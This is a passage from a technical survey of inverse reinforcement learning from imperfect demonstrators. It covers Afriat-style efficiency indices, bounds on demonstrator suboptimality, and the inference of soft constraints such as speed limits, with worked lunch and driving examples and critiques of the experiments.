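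Some problems give the method no information about those weights. If someone can take up to three dishes and each dish has one score, the observer can add dishes to any smaller selection until it has three. With equal weights, all selections of three are equally good, so the loss is zero whatever the person likes. Kitaoka proves that equal weights give zero loss in a wide class of problems with this kind of structure.

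In other cases, no weights can explain the choice. Suppose the dishes score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and the person picks the last. No other dish is at least as good on both qualities, but one of the first two always has a higher weighted total. The person may want some of each quality, which a weighted sum can't represent.

The method also assumes that more is always better. An assistant using it would bring a larger portion to someone who deliberately chose a small one. The method is therefore less useful for discovering what a person wants than for improving decisions when everyone agrees on what counts as better.

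### Contradictory purchases

Economists have long measured how far people's purchases are from optimal. Suppose someone buys 2 apples and 4 pears when apples cost 1 and pears cost 2. When the prices are swapped, they buy 4 apples and 2 pears. Each purchase costs 10, but at the same prices the other would have cost only 8.

If the person always buys the best bundle they can afford and prefers more to less, the first purchase shows that they prefer 2 apples and 4 pears to the other bundle, which they could have bought with money left over. The second purchase shows the opposite, so no fixed preference of this kind explains both.

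Afriat's efficiency index measures the contradiction by shrinking the budgets. We assume only that each purchase was at least as good as everything the person could have bought with a share $e$ of the money, and the index is the largest $e$ that removes the contradictions. Here it is 0.8, because a budget of 8 buys the other bundle with nothing left over. The slack is $1 - e$, so the person behaves as though they might be wasting up to 20% of the money they spend.

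de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, put the slack in a different place. Someone who buys optimally trades goods off at the market rate. If one pear costs as much as two apples, the last pear should be worth two apples to them. Purchases are $\varepsilon$-rationalizable if some utility function keeps this trade-off close to the price ratio for every purchase and every pair of goods $k$ and $l$:

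$$1-\varepsilon \;\leq\; \frac{g_k/g_l}{p_k/p_l} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the price of good $k$, and $g_k$ is the extra utility from a little more of it. The fruit purchases need an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, because they make sense only if the person acts at least once as though apples and pears were equally valuable when one cost twice as much as the other. De Clippel and Rozen prove that $1-e$ is at most the smallest possible $\varepsilon$. A small violation of the market trade-off therefore always means little wasted money, but the reverse isn't true.

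They calculated both measures for 1,182 adults who had each made 25 choices between risky investments. In 15% of all pairs of people, the two measures gave different answers about who was more rational. Neither measure means much unless it is compared with the result for random choices. If each budget contains all the options of the one before, even someone who chooses at random among the options that spend the whole budget will never contradict themselves.

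The measures also don't explain the contradictions. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 fits someone who misreads prices, in which case a trader who noticed could double their own money by trading with that person. It also fits someone who reads prices correctly but cares three times as much about losses as about gains, measured from a reference point that shifts between purchases. If the person liked pears more on the first day and apples more on the second, both purchases could be optimal with no slack.

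## Bounding each demonstrator's suboptimality

The methods in the last section select the reward that needs the least slack. An observer can instead set a limit on the slack in advance and keep every reward that stays within it. The observer then assumes only that the person loses at most $\varepsilon$ compared with the best policy, not that the person acts optimally, and doesn't have to explain the loss.

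### People who do slightly worse than an expert

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use such limits to learn more about the reward of an optimal expert. They give the example of a racing team that can watch test drivers and newcomers as well as professionals. The observer knows that driver 1 is optimal and that every other driver $i$ loses at most $\xi_i$, whatever state they start from:

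$$V^{\pi_1}(s) - V^{\pi_i}(s) \leq \xi_i \quad\text{for every } s.$$

In the lunch example, if a person who chooses optimally always goes to the stall, we learn only that $D$ is at least 0. If we also know that a colleague always goes to the canteen and loses at most 0.5 per lunch, $D$ must lie between 0 and 0.5.

The same reasoning works for longer tasks. Let $\zeta(s,a)$ be the cost of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following the expert, so that it is zero for the expert's own actions. Another driver's loss is the discounted sum of these costs along their route:

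$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \zeta(s_t,a_t)\Big] \leq \xi_i.$$

The bound therefore limits how much this driver can lose by taking actions that the expert doesn't. A driver who copies the expert adds no information, and the most useful driver behaves very differently from the expert but loses little. If the observer instead knows that a driver loses at least $\xi_i$, the worst drivers become the most informative.

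Rare actions make the limit hard to estimate. If the colleague goes to the canteen on only one day in ten and loses at most 0.05 per day on average, the limit on $D$ is again $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$. But after 100 days, the standard error of that 10% is three percentage points, so the limit could easily be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.71. Poiani and colleagues prove that, when the bounds are small, the number of samples needed can grow with the inverse cube of the rarest action's probability, in which case halving that probability would require eight times as many samples.

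### Doing without the expert

Kim and colleagues remove the optimal expert and rely only on the limits. They describe each demonstrator by the shares of discounted time $d^\pi(s,a)$ from the first section, known together as an occupancy measure:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1, so losses are averages per step. If demonstrator $k$ has occupancy measure $d_k$ and loses at most $\varepsilon_k$ per step, the reward must satisfy

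$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d^\pi(s,a) - \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d_k(s,a) \;\leq\; \varepsilon_k.$$

The observer keeps the rewards for which every demonstrator's suboptimality is within its limit. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, because otherwise the observer could meet any limit by making all the rewards smaller.

Consider the original record of 70 stall lunches and 30 canteen lunches. If $D$ is positive, the person loses $D$ on 30% of days, and if it is negative, they lose $-D$ on 70% of days. With $\varepsilon = 0.21$,

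$$0.3\,D \leq 0.21 \quad\text{and}\quad -0.7\,D \leq 0.21, \quad\text{so}\quad -0.3 \leq D \leq 0.7.$$

Suppose a second person with the same tastes goes to the stall on 95% of days and loses at most 0.01. Their behaviour limits $D$ to between −0.0105 and 0.2. This range lies within the first person's range, so it is also the intersection of the two.

In a larger problem, the observer can't compare a demonstrator with every policy separately. Kim and colleagues avoid this by adding a number $v(s)$ for each state and requiring

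$$v(s) \geq r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s') \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Any numbers that meet this condition are at least as high as the best policy's returns. The observer can therefore replace the maximum in the limit with $1-\gamma$ times the average of $v$ over the starting states. Every condition is then linear in $r$ and $v$, so a linear programming solver can search for both together.

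### When another demonstrator helps

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of surviving rewards. It shrinks the set exactly when the new person's loss under some surviving reward exceeds the limit set for them. Among the rewards that survive the first person's record, $D = -0.3$ gives the second person the largest loss, $0.95 \times 0.3 = 0.285$, so any limit below 0.285 excludes some rewards. In the opposite order, the first person would lose at most 0.06 under the rewards that survive the second person's record, so their limit of 0.21 would exclude nothing.

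Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test that doesn't require a search through the surviving rewards. Suppose the earlier demonstrators used $n$ different combinations of state and action, and the new one spends a share $\alpha$ of the time on others. The new demonstrator certainly shrinks the set if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\alpha}{n}.$$

A reward of $1/n$ for each of the old combinations and nothing for the rest shows why. The earlier demonstrators are all optimal under this reward, so they don't rule it out, but the new demonstrator loses $\alpha/n$. If $n = 2$ and a third person has lunch at a new café on 40% of days, any limit below 0.2 rules the reward out. In a grid where earlier demonstrators had used 500 combinations, the limit would have to be below 0.0008 for the same 40%. The test is therefore of little use in large environments, although the exact condition may still hold.

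### How close the surviving rewards are to the truth

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by taking the truly optimal policy and finding the most it could lose under any reward not yet ruled out. In the lunch example, if always going to the stall is optimal, the most it could lose is 0.0105, which occurs when $D = -0.0105$.

They give an upper limit for cases where some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. If $d$ is the mixture's occupancy measure, $d^\star$ is that of the optimal policy, and $\varepsilon$ is the weighted average of the demonstrators' limits, the worst case is at most

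$$\sum_{s,a} \big|d(s,a) - d^\star(s,a)\big| + \varepsilon.$$

Under any surviving reward, the mixture loses at most $\varepsilon$. Since no reward is above 1, the optimal policy can earn less than the mixture by at most the difference in their behaviour. For the second person alone, this gives a bound of $0.05 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.11$, about ten times the actual worst case.

This measure does not show how well an assistant would do if it acted on one of the surviving rewards. If the true $D$ is 0.2 and the assistant settles on −0.01, it will send the person to the canteen every day, for a loss of 0.2 each time.

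Kim and colleagues have a second guarantee that doesn't require anyone to behave almost optimally. Let $\tilde r$ be a wrong reward, under which the optimal policy loses more than $\delta$. Let $r'$ be a reward under which that policy is optimal and demonstrator $k$ loses almost the full amount allowed, between $\varepsilon_k - \delta$ and $\varepsilon_k$. If the optimal policy beats demonstrator $k$ by more under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$, then the demonstrator's loss under $\tilde r$ is more than

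$$\delta + (\varepsilon_k - \delta) = \varepsilon_k,$$

so the observer can reject $\tilde r$. If there is such a demonstrator for every wrong reward, the worst case is at most $\delta$.

This guarantee is attributed to "sufficient coverage", but it requires much more than having somebody demonstrate each correct action. Suppose Anna makes the better choice on Mondays and the worse one on Fridays, while Ben does the opposite. The better choice is worth 0.5 and the worse one nothing, so each of them loses 0.25 per lunch on average. If we swap the two rewards on both days, each of them is still right on one day and still loses 0.25. Even with exactly the right limits on their losses, the observer can't rule out the swapped reward, which ranks the choices wrongly on both days.

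The condition fails here because the optimal policy would have to outperform Anna or Ben under the swapped reward, which gives credit only for things the optimal policy never does. Any such reward causes the same problem, so the guarantee holds only when $\delta$ is large enough to allow for it.

Adding demonstrators also can't reduce the worst case below the smallest $\varepsilon$, except in environments where no policy could lose that much. Under a constant reward, no policy loses anything. We can then raise the reward of some action that the optimal policy never takes, until a policy that ignores this action loses exactly the smallest $\varepsilon$. No demonstrator can lose more than that, so the altered reward satisfies every demonstrator's bound, but the optimal policy loses the full amount.

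### Why majorities can mislead other methods

An observer who maximises likelihood fits a single estimate to all the demonstrators, so a majority of poor demonstrators can outweigh a minority of good ones. Kim and colleagues prove that the error of maximum entropy methods can then remain large even when at least one demonstrator is close to optimal.

Suppose one person goes to the stall on 99% of days and has a limit of 0.01, while 13 others always go to the canteen and each have a limit of 1. No reward is above 1, so the second limit excludes no reward functions. The observer who intersects the sets therefore learns only from the first person. A maximum entropy observer who sets $\beta$ to 1 for the first person and 0.1 for the others infers that the canteen is better by at least 0.5.

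This example depends on the chosen values of $\beta$. A limit of 1 means the observer knows nothing about how well the 13 people choose, and a $\beta$ of 0 would mean the same. Beliaev and Pedarsani estimate each person's $\beta$ from the data instead of fixing it in advance, but with only these records, the 13 people who always agree could easily look like the experts. The limits give the right answer because they contain information that isn't in the choices.

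The example for ranking methods has a similar explanation. The stall is best, the canteen is second and skipping lunch is worst. An observer learns that one person who always goes to the stall and two people who nearly always go to the canteen all do better than someone who skips lunch. The Bradley–Terry estimate gives the entire reward to the canteen because it appears in more of the winning records. The observer who uses limits avoids this error, but only because one of the limits specifies that the stall-goer is optimal. The ranking data doesn't include the fact that the stall-goer also does better than the two canteen-goers.

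### Excluding rewards that say nothing

$D = 0$ always remains possible, as it does under strict optimality. Small negative values also remain possible whenever every $\varepsilon$ is above zero. The observer therefore needs a further rule even to decide which lunch is better.

Kim and colleagues suggest comparing the demonstrators with a baseline policy known to be much worse, and choosing the reward that separates them most. The two people in the lunch example go to the stall on 82.5% of days on average. If the baseline is a coin toss, the difference in reward is $0.325\,D$, so the observer chooses the largest surviving value of $D$, 0.2. That value is the second person's limit divided by 5%, so doubling the limit would double the estimate. The observer's assumption therefore sets the strength of the inferred preference, as the assumed $\beta$ does in the Boltzmann model.

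The rule also needs a suitable baseline. If the baseline went to the stall on 90% of days, the rule would give −0.0105 and reverse the preference. With Anna and Ben, a coin-toss baseline wouldn't help, because their average behaviour is already 50–50.

Another remedy is to require every action that no demonstrator took to be worse than the best action by some margin. If nobody skips lunch, for example, this excludes a constant reward. But it doesn't distinguish the stall from the canteen, since people visited both, and the requirement would be wrong if everyone had overlooked a better place to eat.

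Information about how much better one person does than another is more useful. If the observer knows that the second person earns at least 0.02 more per lunch than the first, then

$$(0.95 - 0.70)\,D \geq 0.02, \quad\text{so}\quad D \geq 0.08.$$

Together with the earlier limits, this puts $D$ between 0.08 and 0.2, and the stall is clearly better.

A minimum loss can have the same effect. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) lets the observer state a range for the loss instead of only a maximum. If the first person loses between 0.03 and 0.21, $D$ is either between −0.3 and −0.043 or between 0.1 and 0.7. The minimum rules out zero but leaves the sign unknown. The second person's record then rules out all the negative values and leaves 0.1 to 0.2. The drawback is that the remaining rewards can form separate pieces, so the observer can't describe them with a single linear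 program.

### Experiments with partial knowledge

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that moved the demonstrator from one square to another. An optimal demonstrator knew how to use all the portals on the way to a goal in the corner. In one test, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew a different single portal. The observer saw 100 routes of 40 steps from each demonstrator and assumed a limit of 0.1 for each.

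The comparison method was maximum entropy with $\beta = 1$ for everyone. The table shows how much the optimal policy would lose under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more portals than the last | Limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows more portals than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
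| Each knows one portal | Limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The method with limits improved greatly as demonstrators were added, even when none of them knew more than one portal. Maximum entropy hardly improved in that test.

The limits can't be the only reason for this. With a limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator, some surviving reward must still have an error of at least 0.1, so the rule for choosing among the surviving rewards accounts for part of the result. The score is also incomplete, because a constant reward would get a perfect 0 despite being useless for planning. The baseline rule avoids constant rewards, but a better test would have been to plan with the inferred reward and measure the result under the true one. The comparison method also used the same $\beta$ for every demonstrator, so it couldn't give more weight to the better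 ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a chain of one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or raise to a power. Five simulated demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers then checked how often the trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name.

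With limits on each demonstrator's suboptimality, the model preferred the correct solution 63.7% of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75.2% after learning from all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. Most of the demonstrators wrote "unknown" wherever a given tool was needed, and maximum entropy assigns high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, which would explain its low score.

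But the method with limits also received a baseline solution in which every tool name was "unknown". The only differences between this baseline and the demonstrations were the correct tool names, so comparing the two revealed the right answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the limits themselves contributed. In most real tasks, nobody could supply a baseline that differs from the demonstrations only where the demonstrations are correct.

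### Where the limit comes from

If $\varepsilon$ is too small, the observer excludes the true reward. If the true $D$ is 0.5, for example, the second person loses 0.025 per lunch, and an observer who sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 for that person wrongly concludes that $D$ is at most 0.2. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the observer learns little. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.5 for the same person, $D$ could be anything from −0.53 to 1, and only the first person's record would narrow that range.

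Every demonstrator adds another chance of setting a limit too small to admit the true reward. If each of 20 limits has an independent 5% chance of being too small, the chance that at least one excludes the true reward is 64%.

When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and gradually reducing them while monitoring performance on separate data and the size of any constraint violations. In the basic method, violations can't show that the limits are too strict, because a constant reward satisfies every constraint even when every $\varepsilon$ is 0. Stricter limits would eventually leave only rewards under which all the demonstrators are optimal. Checking performance requires other evidence about what people want, such as reliable comparisons between good and bad results.

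Poiani and colleagues show how to calculate a limit without knowing the reward. If a person is optimal except that they use a discount factor of $\gamma'$ instead of $\gamma$, and rewards are between 0 and 1, their total loss is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\gamma-\gamma'|}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}.$$

For discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the limit is 20, which is also the most anyone could lose, so it excludes nothing. The limit for people with wrong beliefs about the transition probabilities is similarly loose. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of three percentage points in a single probability makes it useless. Both calculations also assume that the person is optimal in every other respect, so the observer again needs a model of how the person reasons.

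An observer could instead measure how much people lose in tasks where the reward is known, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate $\beta$. This works only if people lose similar amounts when they pursue their own goals.

A sharp cut-off makes the choice of $\varepsilon$ more important than it needs to be. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of someone who eats a muffin when cake is also available. Two candidate rewards give the cake 1, but the first gives the muffin 0.99 and the second gives it 0. Strict optimality rejects both, although the first is almost compatible with the choice. They therefore score each reward by how far the person's loss under it lies outside the permitted range, which is 0.01 for the first reward and 1 for the second.

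Scoring also makes the method practical in large environments. Suppose a reward depends only on whether someone chooses the stall, and they do so in 999 situations out of 1,000. Under strict optimality, the one exception forces $D$ to be 0, so an observer who misses it gets the wrong feasible set. With scoring, the exception changes the average loss by only $D/1000$, which an observer can safely ignore. Lazzati and colleagues prove that estimating the full set can require at least one sample from every state, while the number of demonstrations needed to score a given list of rewards doesn't depend on the number of states. The observer still has to choose a threshold, and a stricter one keeps fewer wrong rewards but rejects more right ones.

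A generous limit on the loss is easier to defend than a model of reasoning, because it remains true whether people forget things, misjudge probabilities or act out of habit. For the person who planned only three steps ahead, a limit of 6.29 would have kept the true value of the far reward among the candidates, though the observer would have learned little.

A limit tight enough to be informative is harder to justify. In the first lunch record, assuming that the person loses at most 0.21 per lunch is almost the same as assuming that $D$ is at most 0.7, which is what the observer wanted to find out. A racing team can measure how many seconds a test driver loses on each lap, but it can't convert those seconds into lost reward unless it already knows how much the driver cares about speed compared with safety.

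## Demonstrators who sometimes break a rule

In the last two sections, slack was the observer's allowance for people falling short of the optimum, with no explanation of why they did. Soft constraints can also describe rules that the demonstrator follows most of the time. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of drivers deciding whether to break the speed limit in an emergency.

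Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers such rules from behaviour. The observer usually knows the reward and infers only the rules, because a rule and a reward can often explain the same behaviour. For example, a driver who never exceeds the speed limit may be obeying the law or may like driving slowly.

Suppose speeding would save a driver time worth 1 unit of reward on every trip, but the driver speeds on only 5 of 100 trips. The observer knows what the time is worth and wants to know whether the driver is following a speed limit.

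### Why one violation defeats a hard rule

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for rules that the demonstrator never breaks. If $C$ is the set of forbidden actions and $\beta$ is 1, the probability of a recorded trajectory $\xi$ that obeys $C$ is

$$P(\xi|C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ obeys } C} e^{R(\xi')},$$

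and any trajectory that breaks $C$ has a probability of zero. A rule that forbids attractive alternatives makes $Z$ smaller, so the recorded trajectories become more likely. The observer therefore looks for the rule that forbids as much as possible of what the model predicts, without forbidding anything the demonstrator did.

With no speed limit, the model predicts speeding on 73% of trips, which fits the record very badly. But a ban on speeding gives the five fast trips a probability of zero, so the observer has to reject it. The observer can infer only that there is no limit, or that the limit is at least as high as the fastest recorded speed. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this problem and say that future work should handle rules that people generally respect but sometimes break.

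Some recent methods still assume that demonstrators never break a rule. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) looks for a rule that the expert satisfies while maximising a known reward. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) treats everything in the demonstrations as safe, so it would count the five fast trips in this example as safe.

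### A penalty for each violation

Glazier and colleagues replace the ban with a price. They subtract an unknown penalty $R^{\text{pen}}$ from the known reward $R^{\text{known}}$:

$$R(s,a,s') = R^{\text{known}}(s,a,s') - R^{\text{pen}}(s,a,s').$$

The penalty is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the car is above the limit. The observer fits the weights with the maximum causal entropy method from the first section, but here already knows part of the reward.

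In the speeding example, the observer raises the penalty $w$ until the predicted share of fast trips falls from 73% to 5%. With $\beta = 1$,

$$\ln\frac{95}{5} = 0 - (1 - w), \quad\text{so}\quad w = 1 + \ln 19 = 3.94.$$

The standard error is about 0.46 because the estimate depends heavily on only five violations. If the driver had never sped, the estimated penalty would be infinite, which is equivalent to a hard rule.

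The choice of $\beta$ matters more here than for an inferred reward used on its own, because the observer adds the penalty to a reward whose scale is already fixed. The same record gives a penalty of 2.47 with $\beta = 2$ and 6.89 with $\beta = 0.5$. If speeding later saves time worth 3, an assistant that plans with a penalty of 2.47 will speed, and one that uses 3.94 won't.

Glazier and colleagues also convert each penalty $w$ into a score between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that an action is forbidden:

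$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(w-\sigma)/\sigma\big)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ combines the standard deviations of the rewards with and without the penalties. The speeding rule scores about 0.93. But an action with no penalty still scores 0.27, and a much larger penalty on speeding would score only about 0.86 because it also increases $\sigma$. The score is useful for comparing environments with different scales, but it isn't a reliable probability.

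In the experiments, simulated demonstrators crossed grids of 81 squares. The penalty was 4 for a straight move and 50 for breaking a rule, and the reward for reaching the goal was 10. One move in ten failed and became a random one. With more demonstrations, the method missed fewer rules and inferred fewer that didn't exist. In a separate test with hard rules and no failed moves, it did better than Scobee and Sastry's method when demonstrations were scarce and about as well when there were more.

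These grids hardly test deliberate rule-breaking. A demonstrator who plans well would break a rule, at a penalty of 50, only if doing so saved more than twelve straight moves, so most violations probably came from failed moves. The observer knew how often moves failed and could allow for it. Glazier and colleagues had not yet run experiments with people.

### A limit on the average

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, assume instead that the demonstrator keeps total violations below a limit $b$ on average:

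$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \leq b.$$

The observer knows the reward $r$ and tries to infer the cost function $c$. The constraint limits the average cost, so a demonstrator can sometimes exceed the limit. For example, a machine limited to an average of three units of energy per task might use four on some tasks. If speeding has a cost of 1 and the average cost per trip can be at most 0.05, a driver who wants to save time will speed on exactly 5% of trips.

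Doubling both the costs and the limit changes nothing, so the observer can fix $b$ in advance. The method then alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward within the limit under the current cost function, and add it to a list.
2. Change the cost function to make the cheapest policy on the list as costly as possible, while keeping the demonstrator's own average cost within the limit.

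Policies that earn more reward than the demonstrator's gradually become too costly. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the process ends with the demonstrator's policy if no other policy earns the same reward. Their practical version raises the cost of a weighted mixture of the listed policies, which is easier to calculate but isn't guaranteed to end with the demonstrator's policy.

They tested it in two grids and two versions of a pole-balancing task. The mean squared error of the inferred cost function was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for an earlier method that learns hard rules. They also applied it to recordings of highway traffic. The rival methods assigned high costs to more of the situations that drivers had been in than theirs did, but nobody knows the true rules those drivers followed.

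### When the situation changes

Someone who follows the best policy within a limit on average violations acts as though each violation had a fixed penalty $\lambda$, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. For a driver who makes no random choices, $\lambda$ is exactly 1, because any other value would make them always speed or never speed. For a driver who follows the maximum causal entropy model with $\alpha = 1$, $\lambda$ is 3.94. The record is therefore consistent with either a fixed penalty or a limit on average violations.

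A penalty and a limit lead to different behavior when the benefit of breaking the rule changes. If speeding saves time worth 5 on every trip, the driver with a penalty of 3.94 will speed on 74% of trips, while the driver with a limit will still speed on 5%. The penalty implied by the limit will therefore rise.

The survey gives a similar example for penalties and hard rules. Suppose a shortcut past a school has a reward of 10 and a detour has a reward of 9, and the driver always takes the detour. Either a ban on the shortcut or a penalty of 1.5 would explain this. If roadworks then reduce the detour's reward to 8, the shortcut is worth 8.5 after the penalty, so an assistant that learned the penalty will drive past the school, while one that learned the ban will still take the detour.

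*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues for explicit constraints because they help learned rewards transfer to new tasks. But inferring a ban on the shortcut is a mistake if the driver would use it in an emergency.

An inferred ban can also fail to transfer because it covers more than the failures themselves. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraints learned from safe demonstrations also include the states from which failure is unavoidable, such as a car driving towards a wall too fast to stop. These states depend on the car's brakes, so a rule learned from one car may be too strict or too lax for another.

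### Rules of different strength

Some violations are much worse than others. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, infer the size of each penalty from demonstrations that a person has sorted into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. For each feature, the observer estimates whether a rule applies to it and how large the penalty is. If $\bar r_i$ is the average reward per step in demonstration $i$, the probability that $i$ belongs to a better group than $j$ is

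$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\beta(\bar r_i - \bar r_j) - m\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a margin $m$. If $\beta$ is 1 and the person prefers $i$ 95% of the time, the difference in reward is 2.94 without a margin and 4.94 with a margin of 2.

In one test, a simulated vehicle crossed an area with two forbidden zones, whose true penalties were 10 and 100. With 60 demonstrations in each of three groups (good, bad and very bad) and no margins, the method correctly identified both zones. The researchers then specified that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad, and adjusted the margins to match, which made the estimated penalties considerably more accurate. But the person supplied much of the information about the penalties' strength directly, and people may find it hard to say that one violation is four times as bad as another.

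### Learners with rules of their own

The observer may also have rules. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that wants to imitate a teacher but has preferences of its own, like a vegetarian whose cooking teacher demonstrates roast chicken. Exact imitation may be impossible, so the learner can depart from the demonstrations but incurs a penalty for doing so.

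Let $\mu_i(\pi)$ be the expected total of feature $i$ under the learner's policy, and $\hat\mu_i$ the total in the teacher's demonstrations. Let $\nu_j(\pi)$ be the expected total of feature $j$ that the learner wants to avoid. The learner solves

$$\max_{\pi,\,\delta,\,\eta \geq 0}\ H(\pi) - C_r\sum_i \delta_i - C_c \sum_j \eta_j$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad |\mu_i(\pi) - \hat\mu_i| \leq \delta_i, \qquad \nu_j(\pi) \leq b_j + \eta_j.$$

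The slack $\delta_i$ is the mismatch with the teacher, and $\eta_j$ is the amount by which the learner breaks its own rule. The learner incurs no penalty for violations up to the limit $b_j$, and a penalty of $C_c$ per unit beyond it.

A teacher who ignores these preferences may teach the learner almost nothing. In one experiment, stars were worth 1 and plus signs 0.9, but the learner disliked objects close to the stars. When the teacher went for the stars, the learner earned an average reward of only 0.01. When the teacher took the learner's preferences into account, the learner earned 7.20, close to the 8.00 earned by a learner with no such preferences. A teacher who didn't know the preferences could adapt by watching what the learner did after each round, and in tests with hard limits this came close to the best possible result.

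Good teaching can therefore mislead an outside observer. If a teacher demonstrates how to collect plus signs for this learner's benefit, an observer who assumes that demonstrations are optimal for the teacher's own reward will wrongly infer that the teacher prefers plus signs to stars.

### Mistakes that look like weak rules

Suppose the driver would never speed on purpose but misses the sign on one trip in 20. The record is the same as before, so the observer again infers a penalty of 3.94 or a limit of 5%. A machine that plans with this penalty will speed deliberately whenever doing so saves more than 3.94, while one that plans with the limit will treat the driver's mistakes as permitted and speed on 5% of ordinary trips.

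Gaurav and colleagues suggest that if the demonstrations are suboptimal, their method will find other constraints that make the demonstrations look optimal.

In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) added random actions to simulated demonstrations until 20%, 50% or 80% of them broke the true rule. Policies learned from data with more violations broke the rule more often. A maximum entropy method performed best, but it also did much worse at 80%.

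Papadimitriou and Brown tested Gaurav and colleagues' method on simulated robots that were penalized for going past a boundary at 8, which some of the demonstrations did. The method tended to place the boundary near the robots' starting position, with a mean squared error of 70. Papadimitriou and Brown's own method had an error of 0.07, but it was also given labels for which demonstrations were good and which were bad, so the comparison shows the value of those labels as much as any advantage of the method.

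An observer can separate a weak rule from an error by looking at trips with different stakes. Suppose speeding is worth 1 on 90 trips and 5 on the other 10. The table shows how many times each kind of driver would speed on average:

| Driver | 90 ordinary trips | 10 urgent trips |
|---|---|---|
| Has a penalty of 3.94 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Has a limit of 5% and plans perfectly | 0 | 5 |
| Misses the sign 5% of the time | 4.5 | 0.5 |

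Even a few urgent trips can help distinguish the penalty from random inattention. If the driver speeds on three out of four, that record is nearly 900 times more likely under the penalty than under inattention. Additional ordinary trips would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

However, a driver in a hurry may also miss more signs. The observer could check for this by adding a warning sound that comes on above the limit. A driver who missed the sign will slow down, while one who decided to speed has no new reason to. The driver's response to the warning is therefore more informative than how often they speed. Behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes, so these tests work only because the observer considers a short list of explanations.

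An observer may be able to choose informative situations instead of waiting for them, as with the planning games earlier. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses where each demonstration starts and ends to reduce uncertainty about the constraint.

Demonstrators who never break a rule can also be misleading, because they may have been unable to break it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies skilled people whose controls make them operate a robot slowly and in separate steps. Similarly, a driver whose car can't exceed the speed limit leaves the same record as one who respects it, and the observer would have to see the driver in a faster car to tell the difference.
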